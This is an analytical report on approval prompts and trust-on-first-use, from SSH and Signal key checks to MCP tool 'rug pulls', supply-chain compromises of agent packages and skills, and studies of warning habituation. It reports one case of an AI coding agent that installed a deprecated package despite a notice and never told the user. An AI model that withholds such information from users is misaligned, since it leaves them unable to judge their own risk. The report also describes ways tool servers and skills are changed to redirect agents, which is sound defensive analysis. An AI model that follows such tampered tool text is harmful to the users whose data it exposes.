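Laboratory studies of messaging apps provide better numbers. Signal encrypts messages so that only the two people in a conversation can read them. Its server distributes each person's public key, and the app stores a contact's key and warns the user if it later changes. To rule out an impostor, the two people have to compare keys in person or by phone, or scan a code from each other's screens.

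In *When SIGNAL hits the Fan* (2016), Schröder, Huber and colleagues gave 28 computer science students phones with Signal installed. The students exchanged messages with "Bob", played by a researcher in another room. The researchers then simulated a compromised Signal server that substituted a false key for Bob's. Messages stopped going through, and all 28 students opened the error notice about Bob's new identity. In the instructions, the researchers told the students to verify Bob and mentioned that they could ask him into the room.

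Seven students compared the keys correctly. Of the 21 who didn't, 13 believed they had verified Bob. Six of those thought that accepting the new key in the dialog was the verification, and four had met him or asked him questions without comparing keys. Eight students never found the page that displays the keys. Even a correct comparison didn't always help. Only three of the seven concluded there had been some kind of attack, and another three thought the app was broken.

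In this experiment, the stored key exposed the substitution every time, but the defence failed because most students couldn't investigate the warning. The participants had some advantages, since they studied computer science and had explicit instructions to verify. In a pilot with six people and less explanation, nobody compared keys. However, the participants had no secrets at stake, and the 2016 app's comparison page showed two long keys without explaining what to do with them. Schröder and colleagues add that WhatsApp, which uses Signal's encryption, hid its notices about changed keys unless the user switched them on. Leaving the notices off spares people the confusion, but they get no warning when a stored key changes.

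Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017) asked in *Is that you, Alice?* whether instruction would help. They tested WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger with pairs of people who already knew each other. One person had to get a credit card number from the other, and both had to make sure they were talking to their friend and that nobody else could read the messages. The study did not simulate an attack.

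Twelve pairs received only this task. Two found and completed the key comparison, and the success rate across all pairs and apps was 14%. The others mostly relied on a familiar voice, a video call or questions that only the friend could answer. These are sensible ways to identify a friend, but they don't reveal a third party who reads the messages and passes them along.

Another 24 pairs first read six slides explaining that someone could intercept their traffic and that they should check that both phones showed the same key. The slides didn't explain where to find the key. The success rate rose to 79%, but successful pairs took about 11 minutes on average to find and complete the comparison.

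That figure overstates security because Vaziripour and colleagues counted any comparison as a success, even when one person sent the key through the conversation they were trying to check. Anyone in control of that conversation could alter the key on the way. The researchers list such methods as less secure, and their counts make it possible to apply a stricter standard. Some figures are upper limits because a pair could use several methods.

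| App | Pairs that compared keys | Pairs that used a secure method | Pairs that texted the key in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viber | 23 of 24 | 23 | Not possible |
| WhatsApp | 19 of 24 | At most 13 | 7 |
| Facebook Messenger | 15 of 24 | At most 8 | 10 |

On this reading, at most 44 of the 72 attempts, or 61%, were sound. Viber did best because it shows the key only during a phone call that it starts for this purpose, which leaves little room for error. Vaziripour and colleagues also describe an earlier study of the app ChatSecure by another group, in which 20% of 20 participants succeeded when they had to compare fingerprints and 85% when they could use a shared secret. People can evidently do the check if the app makes it easy and somebody explains why it matters, but in daily use they don't get that explanation.

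Few people outside the laboratory seem to have checked whether their first contact was genuine. SSH and the messaging apps protected users from later impostors if the users took the warning seriously, and otherwise relied on impostors being rare. Better instructions could improve this protection. Another approach is to get evidence of the contact's identity from a source other than the user.

### Asking independent observers

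In 2008, Wendlandt and colleagues proposed a system for checking unfamiliar SSH server keys. It uses "notaries", servers in different parts of the internet that regularly connect to SSH servers and record the key each one offers. When a client receives a new or changed key, it requests signed records from several notaries and compares them with the key it received.

The client applies two thresholds. A key has a quorum if at least *q* of the *n* notaries report it at the same moment. It has a quorum duration of *d* if it has had a quorum without interruption for the last *d* units of time:

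for every time t′ with t − d ≤ t′ ≤ t, at least q of the n notaries report the key

Suppose the client asks eight notaries and requires six of them to have seen the key for a full day. The developer connects from a café where someone on the wireless network is impersonating her server. The notaries' connections don't pass through the café, so none of them has seen the impostor's key, and the client rejects it. A stronger attacker who controlled the network next to the server could make all eight notaries see the false key, but he would have to keep up the attack for a full day before the client accepted it.

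With a strict setting, the client would also reject a server that is new or whose administrator replaced the key earlier that day. Losing three of the eight notaries would make the client reject every new key. The notaries also learn which servers people contact.

The observers mainly make the client less dependent on an honest first contact, since an attacker must now deceive most of them for a sustained period. They also make alarms easier to investigate, because the client can report, for example, that all of them have seen the same changed key for three weeks, and the user doesn't have to telephone anyone. They don't protect a user who misspells an address, because every observer would correctly confirm that `cf.soruceforge.net` had been using its key all along.

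Wendlandt and colleagues showed that the idea was practical. One server could check several million others a day, and they used a modified SSH client at their university for nearly a year. They evaluated speed and resistance to attack, but not whether people would decide better with fewer warnings, which they called a usability question.

### A public log of what everyone received

A project written in the programming language Go can import modules, which are packages of other people's code, at fixed versions. When the project first downloads a version, Go's build tool computes a fingerprint of the content and stores it in a file called `go.sum`. Any later download of that version has to match the stored fingerprint. By itself, this is trust on first use, because the tool accepts the first copy without asking.

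Since 2019, the tool has by default also consulted a checksum database that Google runs. Before it accepts a version that `go.sum` doesn't list, it looks up the fingerprint recorded there for everyone. The database is a log that only grows. It combines the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on up to a single value, the root, which the database signs. Changing any old entry would change the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, the database sends about log₂ *N* fingerprints for *N* entries, or roughly 20 for a million.

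The build tool stores the latest root it has seen and checks that each new root extends the same log. To give one developer a different answer from everyone else, the database would therefore have to maintain a separate log for her, which anyone could discover by comparing her root with other people's.

The developer also relies less on luck for the first download to be genuine, because it must match what the database recorded when somebody first requested that version. An attacker who wants to reach one company would have to serve the same altered code to everybody, and others may notice it. The log also makes alarms more meaningful. A server may have good reason to replace its key, but a published version is never supposed to change, so every mismatch is worth investigating.

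A public log makes inspection possible, but somebody still has to do it. Website certificates have a similar log, which Neef and Wisiol used to collect most of the names for their study of SSH. A log can't reveal that a module's author has published harmful code, because everyone receives the same code and all the fingerprints match. Companies can also exempt their private modules, because a lookup would reveal the modules' names. For those modules, the tool goes back to trusting whatever arrives first.

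## What happens to an approval when the tool changes?

Go's build tool detects when a module changes because it stores a fingerprint of the content. AI hosts often store something much less specific. The rule that the developer saved for her mail tool, `mcp__mail__send_message`, contains only names, so it will keep matching even if the publisher rewrites the tool.

Security researchers call a malicious change to an approved tool a rug pull. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) defines it as a provider changing what the tool does, or what data it reaches, without triggering a new request for consent. In the paper's example, a user approves a wallpaper tool that may go online and change her desktop background. Weeks later, the provider alters the tool to also search her documents for financial files and upload them. The tool's name and version stay the same, so the host doesn't ask for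 approval again.

Whether the host detects a change depends on the binding, meaning what the approval is attached to. The table applies to hosts that compare what they have stored with what they receive and prompt the user if the two differ.

| What the host remembers | Changes that raise a prompt | Changes that pass silently |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the server or tool | A new name | A new description, new code or a new owner |
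| Publisher's signing key | A release signed with another key | Anything signed with the same key |
| Version number | A new number | New dependencies, or new code on a remote server that reports the same number |
| Fingerprint of the tool's definition | Any edit to the name, description or input format | New code behind the same definition |
| Fingerprint of the code | Any edit to the files it covers | Dependencies it leaves out, and anything the tool fetches while running |

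### Names, publishers and versions

Binding an approval to a name is the weakest choice, but MCP doesn't require anything stronger. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, point out that the protocol doesn't require servers to have a cryptographic identity or require any check on their content. A host trusts a server because of its web address or its location on the user's disk.

An MCP server's address can pass to a new owner. Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, reports that the security company OX Security examined more than 15,000 MCP servers and found that over 2% of their hostnames no longer led anywhere, and that anyone could buy some of them. A host that remembers only the address would treat the buyer as the original publisher. The buyer could also get a valid website certificate, because a certificate shows only who controls the address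 now.

If the host stored the publisher's signing key instead, the buyer would fail the check, and the real publisher could still release updates without interrupting anyone. But the approval would cover everything released in the publisher's name, including anything an intruder managed to release. On 17 November 2026, an attacker put two harmful versions of Microsoft's official `agent-framework` package, a toolkit for building agents, on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), both versions contained code for stealing passwords and keys while the framework worked as usual. The second appeared after PyPI had quarantined the first. Anyone who trusted everything published under Microsoft's name would have accepted both. A separate signing key would have helped only if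 the attacker hadn't obtained it too.

*MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) describes a similar compromise two months before the Microsoft case. It affected an agent plugin from a legitimate maker of memory software.

Pinning, which means recording the exact version or a fingerprint of the approved content, would have protected users of the Microsoft package. Version 1.26.0 was clean, and a project pinned to it would not have picked up either harmful release.

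Pinning a tool to one version can still leave most of its code free to change. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an MCP server that the security company Corelight ran in its lab with a configuration that named one fixed release. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies (the other packages it needs), although nobody changed the configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one for cryptography. The project had published a list of fingerprints for its dependencies, but the program that launched the server didn't use the list and installed whatever versions were available from the registry each time it rebuilt the installation.

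Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, following the publisher's installation instructions would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch or every new installation. The sample is small and not random, but a careful user who followed those instructions would have had the same problem.

### Why a fingerprint of the definition doesn't cover the code

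A host can easily fingerprint a tool's definition, because it already has the text. It computes

f = H(name, description, input format)

where H is a function that turns any text into a short code, and in practice gives a different code if even one character changes. The host stores *f* with the approval and recomputes it whenever the server sends its definitions. This would catch a server that Pillar Security described in August 2026, which returned harmless tool descriptions at first and harmful ones only after some use. A host that remembered only the tools' names would have noticed nothing.

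But the definition is only a description of the tool. Suppose the developer's mail server runs on the publisher's machines. Her host sends it a recipient and a message, and the server replies that it has sent the mail. Between two messages, the publisher could replace the server's program with one that also keeps a copy of every message. The definition of `send_message` would stay the same, and so would *f*. Her host can't fingerprint the program because the program stays on the publisher's machines. The server could report a fingerprint of its own code, but a dishonest publisher could make it keep reporting the old one.

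A local server's code arrives on the user's machine, where the host can check it. Corelight tried this with five servers. It fixed each to an exact version of its source code, installed it once using a list of fingerprints that covered the dependencies, and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their installed packages always matched the list from the day of installation.

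The drawback of pinning is that the code gets old. In one of the servers, 40 packages were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of these affected security. Someone has to keep watching for flaws and approving new versions.

A fingerprint also can't show that unchanged code has become dangerous. The maintainers of Anthropic's early reference servers for MCP archived them in May 2025 and no longer fix them. Researchers at the security company Glow have since found four serious flaws in those servers. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026), the deprecated packages that Glow counted have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. In one session, an agent looked up a package and received the notice "This package is deprecated", but installed it anyway and never told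 the user. An approval bound to the code would remain valid here because the code hasn't changed. To warn the user, the host would need to check for such notices and pass them on.

Finally, the host has to enforce the fingerprint. AIR, a company that sells scanners for agent add-ons, claims in its September 2026 report *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini all failed to enforce plugins' pinned fingerprints, and that users had to update the agents to be safe.

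### Skills that refer to outside text

Skills are usually easier to pin to one version than servers. *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (Help Net Security, 2026), which summarises an analysis by Noma Security, reports that a skill is typically a set of static files that someone updates by hand. An MCP server set to "latest" instead fetches new package versions every time the agent loads it. A host could fingerprint a skill's whole folder and ask for approval again if any file changed.

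The fingerprint covers only the text inside the folder. Suppose the skill for release announcements tells the agent to follow the company's style guide at a web address. The fingerprint includes the address but not the page, so anyone who can edit the page can change what the agent does, and every file in the folder will still match. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026, AIR published a harmless test skill and changed the outside content it referred to after the skill had passed review.

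Snyk, another security company, audited 3,984 skills and lists outside addresses that control an agent's behaviour at run time as a separate class of risk. The obvious remedy is to copy the style guide into the folder, where the fingerprint covers it. But then every copy has to be updated when the guide changes, which is probably why it was kept at a shared address. Some skills also need text that is new each time, such as today's list of changes, so a person can't approve it in advance.

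### What MCP requires after a change, and which hosts ask again

An MCP server can announce a change to its tools with a message usually called the "tool list changed" notice. In the November 2025 version of the specification, a server declares whether it sends these notices when it connects. If it does, it "SHOULD" send one when its list of tools changes. The notice doesn't contain the new definitions or identify the tool that changed, so the host has to request the list again to see what is different.

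The specification doesn't require the host to compare the new definitions with the old ones, show the user the difference or withdraw earlier approvals. A malicious server can also leave out the change notice, and even a server that follows the specification doesn't need to send one if only the code behind the tools has changed.

Each host's developers therefore decide whether to ask again. In August 2025, the security company Check Point disclosed a flaw in the code editor Cursor, catalogued as CVE-2025-54136. Cursor asked the user once to approve a server in a project's shared configuration. It then kept the approval for the server's name, even if someone with access to the project later changed the command that started the server. A developer who downloaded her team's latest changes could end up running a command she had never seen.

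Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3, which prompts the user for approval again after any change to a server's entry. Check Point found that adding a single space was enough to trigger the prompt. But the program may change while its launch command stays the same. The entry for the developer's mail server would contain `npx -y @example/mail-server`, which names no version. The registry can supply a new release under that command, and Cursor would not prompt again because the entry had not changed.

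Other hosts differ in what brings the prompt back:

- Claude Code's permission rules go by name, so a rewritten description doesn't cancel a rule.
- Codex also goes by name, but an edit to a tool's labels can change whether the user gets a prompt.
- VS Code's documentation from 2025 describes a new trust prompt when a server's configuration changes. By late 2026, trusting the project folder was enough for servers that came with the project.

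OX Security also found that editors differed in how they responded to a harmful server configuration. Copilot showed an explicit warning, while Windsurf could run the configuration's command without any clicks from the user.

When OX reported in April 2026 that a server's configuration can run any command, Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability. It argued, in a statement quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, that an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That is a fair description when an agent proposes the edit and the host shows it to the user, but not in the Cursor case, where a colleague's edit arrived with the rest of the team's work. The differences between hosts also support OX's broader objection that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover and fix the problem.

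### Were harmful tools clean when people approved them?

Asking again after a change helps only if the tool was harmless when the user first approved it. The package `postmark-mcp` is a well-known case that fits this assumption. It let agents send email through the mail service Postmark, but Postmark hadn't published it. In September 2025, when the package had about 1,500 downloads a week, Koi Security warned that it was copying every email to an outsider.

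Clean versions seem to have come first. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* reports that, according to Koi, the copying began with version 1.0.16. BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP Server discovered* likewise advises only people with version 1.0.16 or later to uninstall the package. Koi counted 15 earlier versions that worked as intended.

A user who had pinned one of those versions would have been safe. Binding the approval to the package's name or publisher wouldn't have helped, because neither changed. A fingerprint of the tool definitions probably wouldn't have helped either, because the harmful change was in the code. Even a prompt before each message would have shown only the recipients the model entered, not the one the server added.

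OX Security's report *Plug and Pray* suggests that it is unusual for a malicious component to start clean and change later. The company analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026, including packages, MCP servers and skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, "82% were malicious in their first observed version", so there was no clean version to compare them against.

The magazine doesn't say what the 82% is a share of, but the most plausible reading is that 82% of the MCP servers OX flagged were already malicious when OX first saw them. The figure comes directly after others about MCP servers, and OX reports the types of attack it found as shares of "flagged" servers. The 82% can hardly be a share of all MCP servers, since then most servers in use would be malicious.

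If that is right, at most 18% of the flagged servers had a clean version on record. For the rest, trust on first use would have recorded a harmful tool as trusted. Every later fingerprint check would have passed because the tool had not changed.

There are several reasons not to apply the figure directly to users, though:

- The first version that OX observed may not be the first that the publisher released. A server that was clean until June and harmful in July could count as malicious from the start.
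- OX counts servers and not the people who use them. A malicious server that nobody installed weighs as much as a popular one that turned harmful later.
- Changes on remote servers are hard to observe. OX found that 67% of servers, apparently of all the MCP servers it studied, ran on machines that the publisher controls, where outsiders can't verify the code.
- OX sells software security products, so it benefits if companies conclude that their existing checks are inadequate.

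Zenity Labs, another security company, found attackers who cloned existing skills and added credential-stealing code later, according to TechRadar's August 2026 article *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads. That figure overstates the number of people affected, because automated systems download software too, but the case shows that a few tools that turn harmful late can reach many users. Most harmful tools may be dangerous from first use, but most of the people harmed could well be harmed by later changes. Nobody seems to have measured this.

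### Signed and versioned definitions

Bhatt and colleagues propose an extension to MCP called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which combines several bindings. The publisher writes a definition that includes the tool's version and the permissions it needs, and signs the whole definition with a private key. The host then checks it as follows:

1. If the signature doesn't match the publisher's public key, the host rejects the tool.
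2. If the host has never seen the tool, it asks the user to approve it.
3. If the version is newer than the approved one, it asks again.
4. If the version is the same but the definition's fingerprint has changed, it records possible tampering and asks again.
5. If the version is older than the approved one, the host's own policy decides whether to allow it, warn the user or block it.

After an approval, the host stores the version, the fingerprint and the permissions. An unchanged definition passes without a prompt.

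This would improve on remembering names. An impostor couldn't sign as the publisher, and a publisher couldn't quietly rewrite a description or ask for more permissions. But the host must first obtain the publisher's genuine public key. Bhatt and colleagues suggest shipping keys with the host, or using a trusted registry or a system of certificates. Each needs an organisation to run it, an expense that SSH avoided.

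ETDI is weaker against its own example, a wallpaper tool whose provider changes the program on the server without changing the tool's name or version. If the signed definition also stays the same, every check passes and the user gets no prompt. ETDI's rules require a new version whenever a tool's functionality changes, but a malicious provider can ignore them.

Bhatt and colleagues partly anticipate this. They suggest the definition could include a fingerprint of the server's interface, meaning the requests it accepts and the replies it gives, so that a changed interface would require a new version. But a tool can misuse the data it receives without changing its interface. ETDI gives the user good evidence of what the publisher promised and when the promise changed. Someone would have to inspect or monitor a remote server to find out whether it behaves as promised.

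Bhatt and colleagues have published demonstration code for ETDI. When Shen and colleagues surveyed MCP in March 2026, they still recommended signed definitions to fill a gap in the protocol. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* similarly complains that open-source registries took 15 years to develop signatures and records of where a package came from, and that agent tools launched without either.

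### The cost of asking again

Even a perfect binding between an approval and a tool only produces a prompt that somebody has to read. Suppose a user has ten tools and each publisher releases an update every two weeks. A host that prompts her about every change will show her 10 × 26 = 260 prompts a year. Suppose exactly one of these updates is harmful, and its prompt contains enough information for her to recognise that.

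A reader who catches 90% of harmful updates has a 10% chance of approving this one, and a reader who catches 10% has a 90% chance, which is only slightly better than never being asked. Both answer 259 prompts about harmless updates. Averaged over many years, the careful reader answers about 289 prompts for each harmful update she stops, and the careless reader answers 2,600.

A careful reader who spends five minutes on each update spends almost 22 hours a year on them. Someone who clicks after five seconds spends 22 minutes. The careless reader gets more protection per minute because he spends so little time for a 10% chance of stopping an attack, but the prompts don't protect him from most attacks.

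One harmful update per user per year is also a very pessimistic assumption. If only one user in a thousand received a harmful update each year, careful readers would together spend about 24,000 hours for each attack they stopped. That might be reasonable for an administrator whose tools can reach a company's firewall, but it would be hard to justify for somebody who uses an agent to organize a reading list.

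A host could ask less often, for instance only when an update changes a tool's description or permissions. The share of harmful updates stopped would then be

s × p

where *s* is the share of harmful updates that still trigger a prompt and *p* is the share of those that the reader catches. Suppose that asking about everything leaves the reader with *p* = 0.1, while a tenth as many prompts would raise it to 0.5. The shorter list is safer as long as *s* is above 0.2, that is, if more than one harmful update in five still triggers a prompt. A change like the one in `postmark-mcp` would probably never appear on it.

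Users also make the mistake of refusing harmless updates. A cautious user who refuses one in 20 of them would turn down about 13 a year, and some of those would contain security fixes. If her host keeps the old version until she agrees, she continues to run a tool with flaws that the publisher has already fixed.

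## Why do people approve without reading, and can a different dialog prevent it?

Suppose the developer never chose "don't ask again" and is now answering the `send_message` prompt for the fortieth time. The window looks the same as it did the previous 39 times, except that the recipient is a stranger. She clicks "Yes" and goes back to her tests.

Her mistake could have at least four causes. Through habituation, she may have stopped noticing the text of a dialog that had come up so often without consequence. She may have decided that reading the prompts isn't worth her time. She may have read the address without understanding what would happen. Or she may have been thinking about the tests. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) mentions all four as reasons security warnings fail. For the second, it cites a 2009 paper by Herley, subtitled "The Rational Rejection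 of Security Advice by Users".

Each cause needs a different remedy. A single click isn't enough to identify the cause, but responses to a series of prompts under different conditions could be.

| Explanation | What an observer would see | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | She reads the first prompts and then fewer of them; a break or a new-looking dialog restores her attention, although the risk is the same | Fewer prompts, or prompts that look different |
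| A judgement that reading doesn't pay | She reads more when a mistake would cost her more or harmful requests are more common; the dialog's look makes no difference | Fewer false alarms, text that takes less time to read, more at stake |
| Failure to understand | She gets even the first prompt wrong with plenty of time, and can repeat its text afterwards | Clearer text, or a reviewer who knows more |
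| Attention on the main task | She misses even the first prompt if it interrupts her, but catches it between tasks | Better timing |

The judgement that reading doesn't pay can be quite reasonable. Reading saves her more than it costs only if

h × r × L > t

where *h* is the share of prompts that are harmful, *r* is the chance that reading makes her refuse a harmful request she would otherwise approve, *L* is the loss from approving it, measured in working time, and *t* is the time it takes to read a prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, reading catches half of those, and each prompt takes ten seconds to read. The loss must then exceed 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours of work. Sending test results to a stranger probably costs her less than that. Sending out customer records would cost far more, but most of that loss would fall on her employer and its customers, and she may not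 count it.

Asking people why they ignore warnings doesn't separate the explanations well. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues report that in a 2012 laboratory study by Krol, Moroz and Sasse, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those said it was because they saw warnings every day. That answer could come from someone who no longer notices warnings or from someone who has learned that they are usually false.

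### What repetition does to attention

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, used brain scans to measure how people respond to security warnings they have already seen. They scanned 25 people, who each saw 560 images, according to the technology site Techworks. KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, describes a "precipitous drop" in visual processing after a single repeat, and a large overall drop after 13, in its post *Why your brain shuts down when you see a security alert*. The researchers also tested "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance. People got used to these much less than to ordinary warnings, both in the scans and in a second experiment that tracked mouse movements.

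Most people see warnings over weeks, and their attention might recover during the breaks in between. To find out, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people for about half an hour on each of five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each. Eighty showed warnings that always looked the same, and another 80 showed warnings with a symbol, a red background, or a wobbling or zooming motion.

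Activity in the brain's visual areas fell with each repeat during a session. People's eyes also rested on fewer points in an image, falling from an average of 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight. When a warning first appeared the next day, people's eyes rested on 0.37 more points than at its last appearance the day before, a small gain compared with the 1.75 lost over the week. The scans also showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but no statistically significant recovery on the fifth. Attention to changing warnings declined more slowly but recovered no better overnight.

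People might look less at a familiar warning and still respond safely, because they recognise it and know what to do. *When Tuning Out Helps* (Guo, Mudgal and Sikolia, 2025) argues that this can happen with misinformation labels on short videos, where viewers may ignore the label but stay cautious by reflex. So far, the evidence is only pilot data.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that measured decisions. They built an app store for Android phones and asked students to download and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the app's permissions. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app with permission to do one of four things: charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. For about half of the students, the list always had the same design.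 For the others, the design changed each time, using 16 variations. The 102 students whose results counted saw 7,248 lists in total, or about five each per day, and 2,695 included a forbidden permission.

At the start, both groups refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the students with the unchanging design refused 55%, and those with the changing design refused 76%.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the individual decisions. Leaving out its term for breaks, the model for the unchanging design is roughly

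ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2.08 − 0.027*n*

where *p* is the probability of refusing a risky app and *n* is the number of lists a student has already seen. This gives 89% at the start. After 71 lists, the average number in three weeks, it gives 54%. With the changing design, the coefficient of *n* is about −0.012, so each list reduced caution less than half as much.

In the same model, the odds of a correct refusal were about 2.2 times as high after a break of at least a day. That supports the recovery seen in the scans, but the estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

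### Habit or good judgement?

A lack of understanding can't easily explain this decline, because the students had passed a quiz on the four forbidden permissions and refused most of the risky apps in the first days.

It is harder to rule out that students decided refusing wasn't worthwhile. None of those who installed a risky app was harmed, so some may have concluded that the warnings were false, which researchers call the "crying wolf" effect. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues reply that this was true for both groups, yet the group with the changing design remained more careful. This is a good answer for the 21-point difference between the groups, since both faced the same apparent risk. The changing designs also weren't simply more alarming, because then that group should have refused more apps from the start. But that group's refusals still fell by 11 points, and either habituation or experience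 could explain this part of the decline.

Another set of experiments gave people no task other than answering dialogs. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) asked people recruited online to click "Yes" on as many dialogs as they could within a time limit. One field in the dialog was irrelevant to the answer until its text changed to an instruction to click "No" to finish early. Only 14% noticed immediately, according to Vance, Jenkins and colleagues. The follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), varied how many dialogs people saw before the change, from one to 20, or as many as they could answer in 150 seconds. With more repetition, the share who noticed immediately fell to about a third.

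Participants had no task except answering dialogs, so people can miss a change in a dialog even when no other work distracts them. But ignoring the field was sensible because it had been useless every time before, and participants who missed the new text only had to work a little longer.

In a study with 1,236 participants, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019, *Replication*) repeated this experiment and then added a version with money at stake. Each click through a false alarm added a small amount to a bonus, heeding a false alarm left the bonus unchanged, and clicking through a genuine warning wiped it out. (For ethical reasons, everyone received the maximum in the end.) People ignored significantly fewer genuine warnings when money was at stake, and the effect was larger when each click earned more. Losing the bonus for the first time also made them slightly more careful.

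Participants took more care when a mistake had worse consequences, as the judgement explanation predicts. But repetition still made people less careful in both versions, so habituation also played a part. Stakes also mattered in an earlier banking experiment that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe. Two thirds of participants who played a role ignored every sign of danger, compared with a third of those who used their own passwords.

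The Signal experiment described earlier is better evidence of failure to understand than any of these. Every student noticed the warning about the changed key, but most didn't check the new key correctly, so a more eye-catching notice would hardly have helped them.

### Can the habit carry over to a dialog nobody has seen before?

People who get used to accepting one dialog may also accept others that look like it, so even the first prompt from a new tool may not get a fresh look. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found early signs of this in *Trained to accept?*. They showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of a real online privacy tool, varying its design in three ways (2 × 2 × 3 versions). The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more people accepted it. Polite requests and buttons that pointed to a voluntary choice reduced acceptance, although earlier research in social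 psychology had found that politeness makes people more willing to agree.

Böhme and Köpsell argue that people click through licence agreements so often that they also accept anything that looks like one. They treated quick answers and not opening the online help as signs of a reflex. The experiment was very large, and its participants had taken the trouble to install a privacy tool. But it randomised the look of the dialog, not people's past experience with licences, so habit as the cause is an inference. The layout may also have led people to think the program wouldn't run unless they agreed, in which case accepting was a considered choice.

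Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested the carry-over more directly by creating the habit themselves. They asked 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons, with ten seconds for each picture and a small penalty for mistakes. After each picture, participants had to click "continue" on a notice about their score. Once, a browser dialog appeared instead, apparently because of a website in the task. Half of the participants saw it after the first picture and the other half after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 notices.

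The percentages in the table are calculated from the odds in the researchers' model. There were about 60 people in each group.

| Browser dialog | Resembles the score notice? | Approved with no earlier notices | Approved after 14 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for the user's location | Closely | 25% | 46% |
| Request to install a browser extension | Fairly closely | 25% | 39% |
| Saving a program to disk | Little | 3% | 3% |
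| Opening a spreadsheet that can run code | Little | 13% | 8% |

No participant had seen any of these four dialogs earlier in the experiment, but a few minutes of clicking "continue" nearly doubled the approval rate for the location request. The result for the extension is weaker and only just significant on a one-sided test. The two changes in the bottom rows are not significant.

People also answered faster after the notices, taking about 3.1 seconds for the location request instead of 4.2. To check whether people were tired or rushing, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a browser dialog. The notices had no measurable effect on how fast people responded to the duck, so general fatigue is an unlikely explanation.

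The evidence that resemblance causes the effect is weaker. The four dialogs also differed in subject, and the one about saving a program to disk looked so out of place in the task that almost everyone refused it from the start. People also answered that dialog faster after the notices (p = 0.021), although Vance, Eargle and colleagues count it as unchanged. They acknowledge that people may have become absorbed in the pictures or learned where to click.

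A longer study with the same name, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), adds two field experiments and one with brain scans. It again finds that habits formed on ordinary notifications carry over to security warnings, and that warnings are less prone to this when they look different or require a different action. It also suggests that the carry-over can occur even in people who can consciously tell the two apart, which would limit the value of training people to do so.

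### What happened when researchers changed the dialog

Varying the dialog's appearance is the approach that has been tested over the longest period. In the app-store experiment, it raised refusals by 21 percentage points after three weeks, although refusals were still falling. The benefit seems to come from the variation rather than from a striking design. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested a dialog that always showed the key field in yellow on black, like a road sign. Busse and colleagues report that dialogs altered only in color and contrast were no better than plain ones once people had got used to them.

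The drawbacks of constantly changing the dialog are less clear. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues analysed only decisions about risky apps, so nobody knows whether the students who saw changing designs also refused more safe ones. People may also find the changes irritating. Campus Technology's *Research* (2018), an article about this experiment, describes the goal as variation that makes people "pay attention without being annoyed". In *Rotating Online Behavior Change Interventions Increases Effectiveness But Also Increases Attrition*, Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein studied tools that help people limit their time online. They found that switching between designs made the tools work better but also made more people abandon them. Similarly, people who tire of an agent's prompts can often turn them off.

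Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested dialogs that try to make users attend to the important fact before they can approve. In the first experiment, people reviewing online games came to a site that seemed to need a Microsoft plug-in. An imitation Windows dialog then named the publisher, which for some participants was "Miicr0s0ft". The researchers compared an ordinary dialog with several that temporarily blocked the "install" button. In one, the publisher's name appeared gradually over four seconds. In others, users had to move the mouse across the name or type it out. They could always refuse or close the dialog immediately.

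The best designs cut the share of people who chose the less safe option by up to half. A second experiment, with a game that requested access to all files and folders, found effects of similar size in a smaller sample. In both experiments, people saw the dialog only once. In the repeated-dialog experiment, designs that blocked the button made people two to three times as likely to notice the changed field. If 14% notice it in an ordinary dialog, then roughly 28% to 42% noticed it with these designs, and most people still missed it.

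The follow-up compared the designs over more repetitions. According to Busse and colleagues, typing the text and moving the mouse across it both resisted habituation well. But typing took significantly longer and, unlike the mouse movement, didn't get faster with practice. The researchers therefore recommended the mouse movement, and Busse and colleagues confirmed that it helps. All these tests took place in a single session, so they can't show whether, after a month, people would have learned to move the mouse across a name without reading it.

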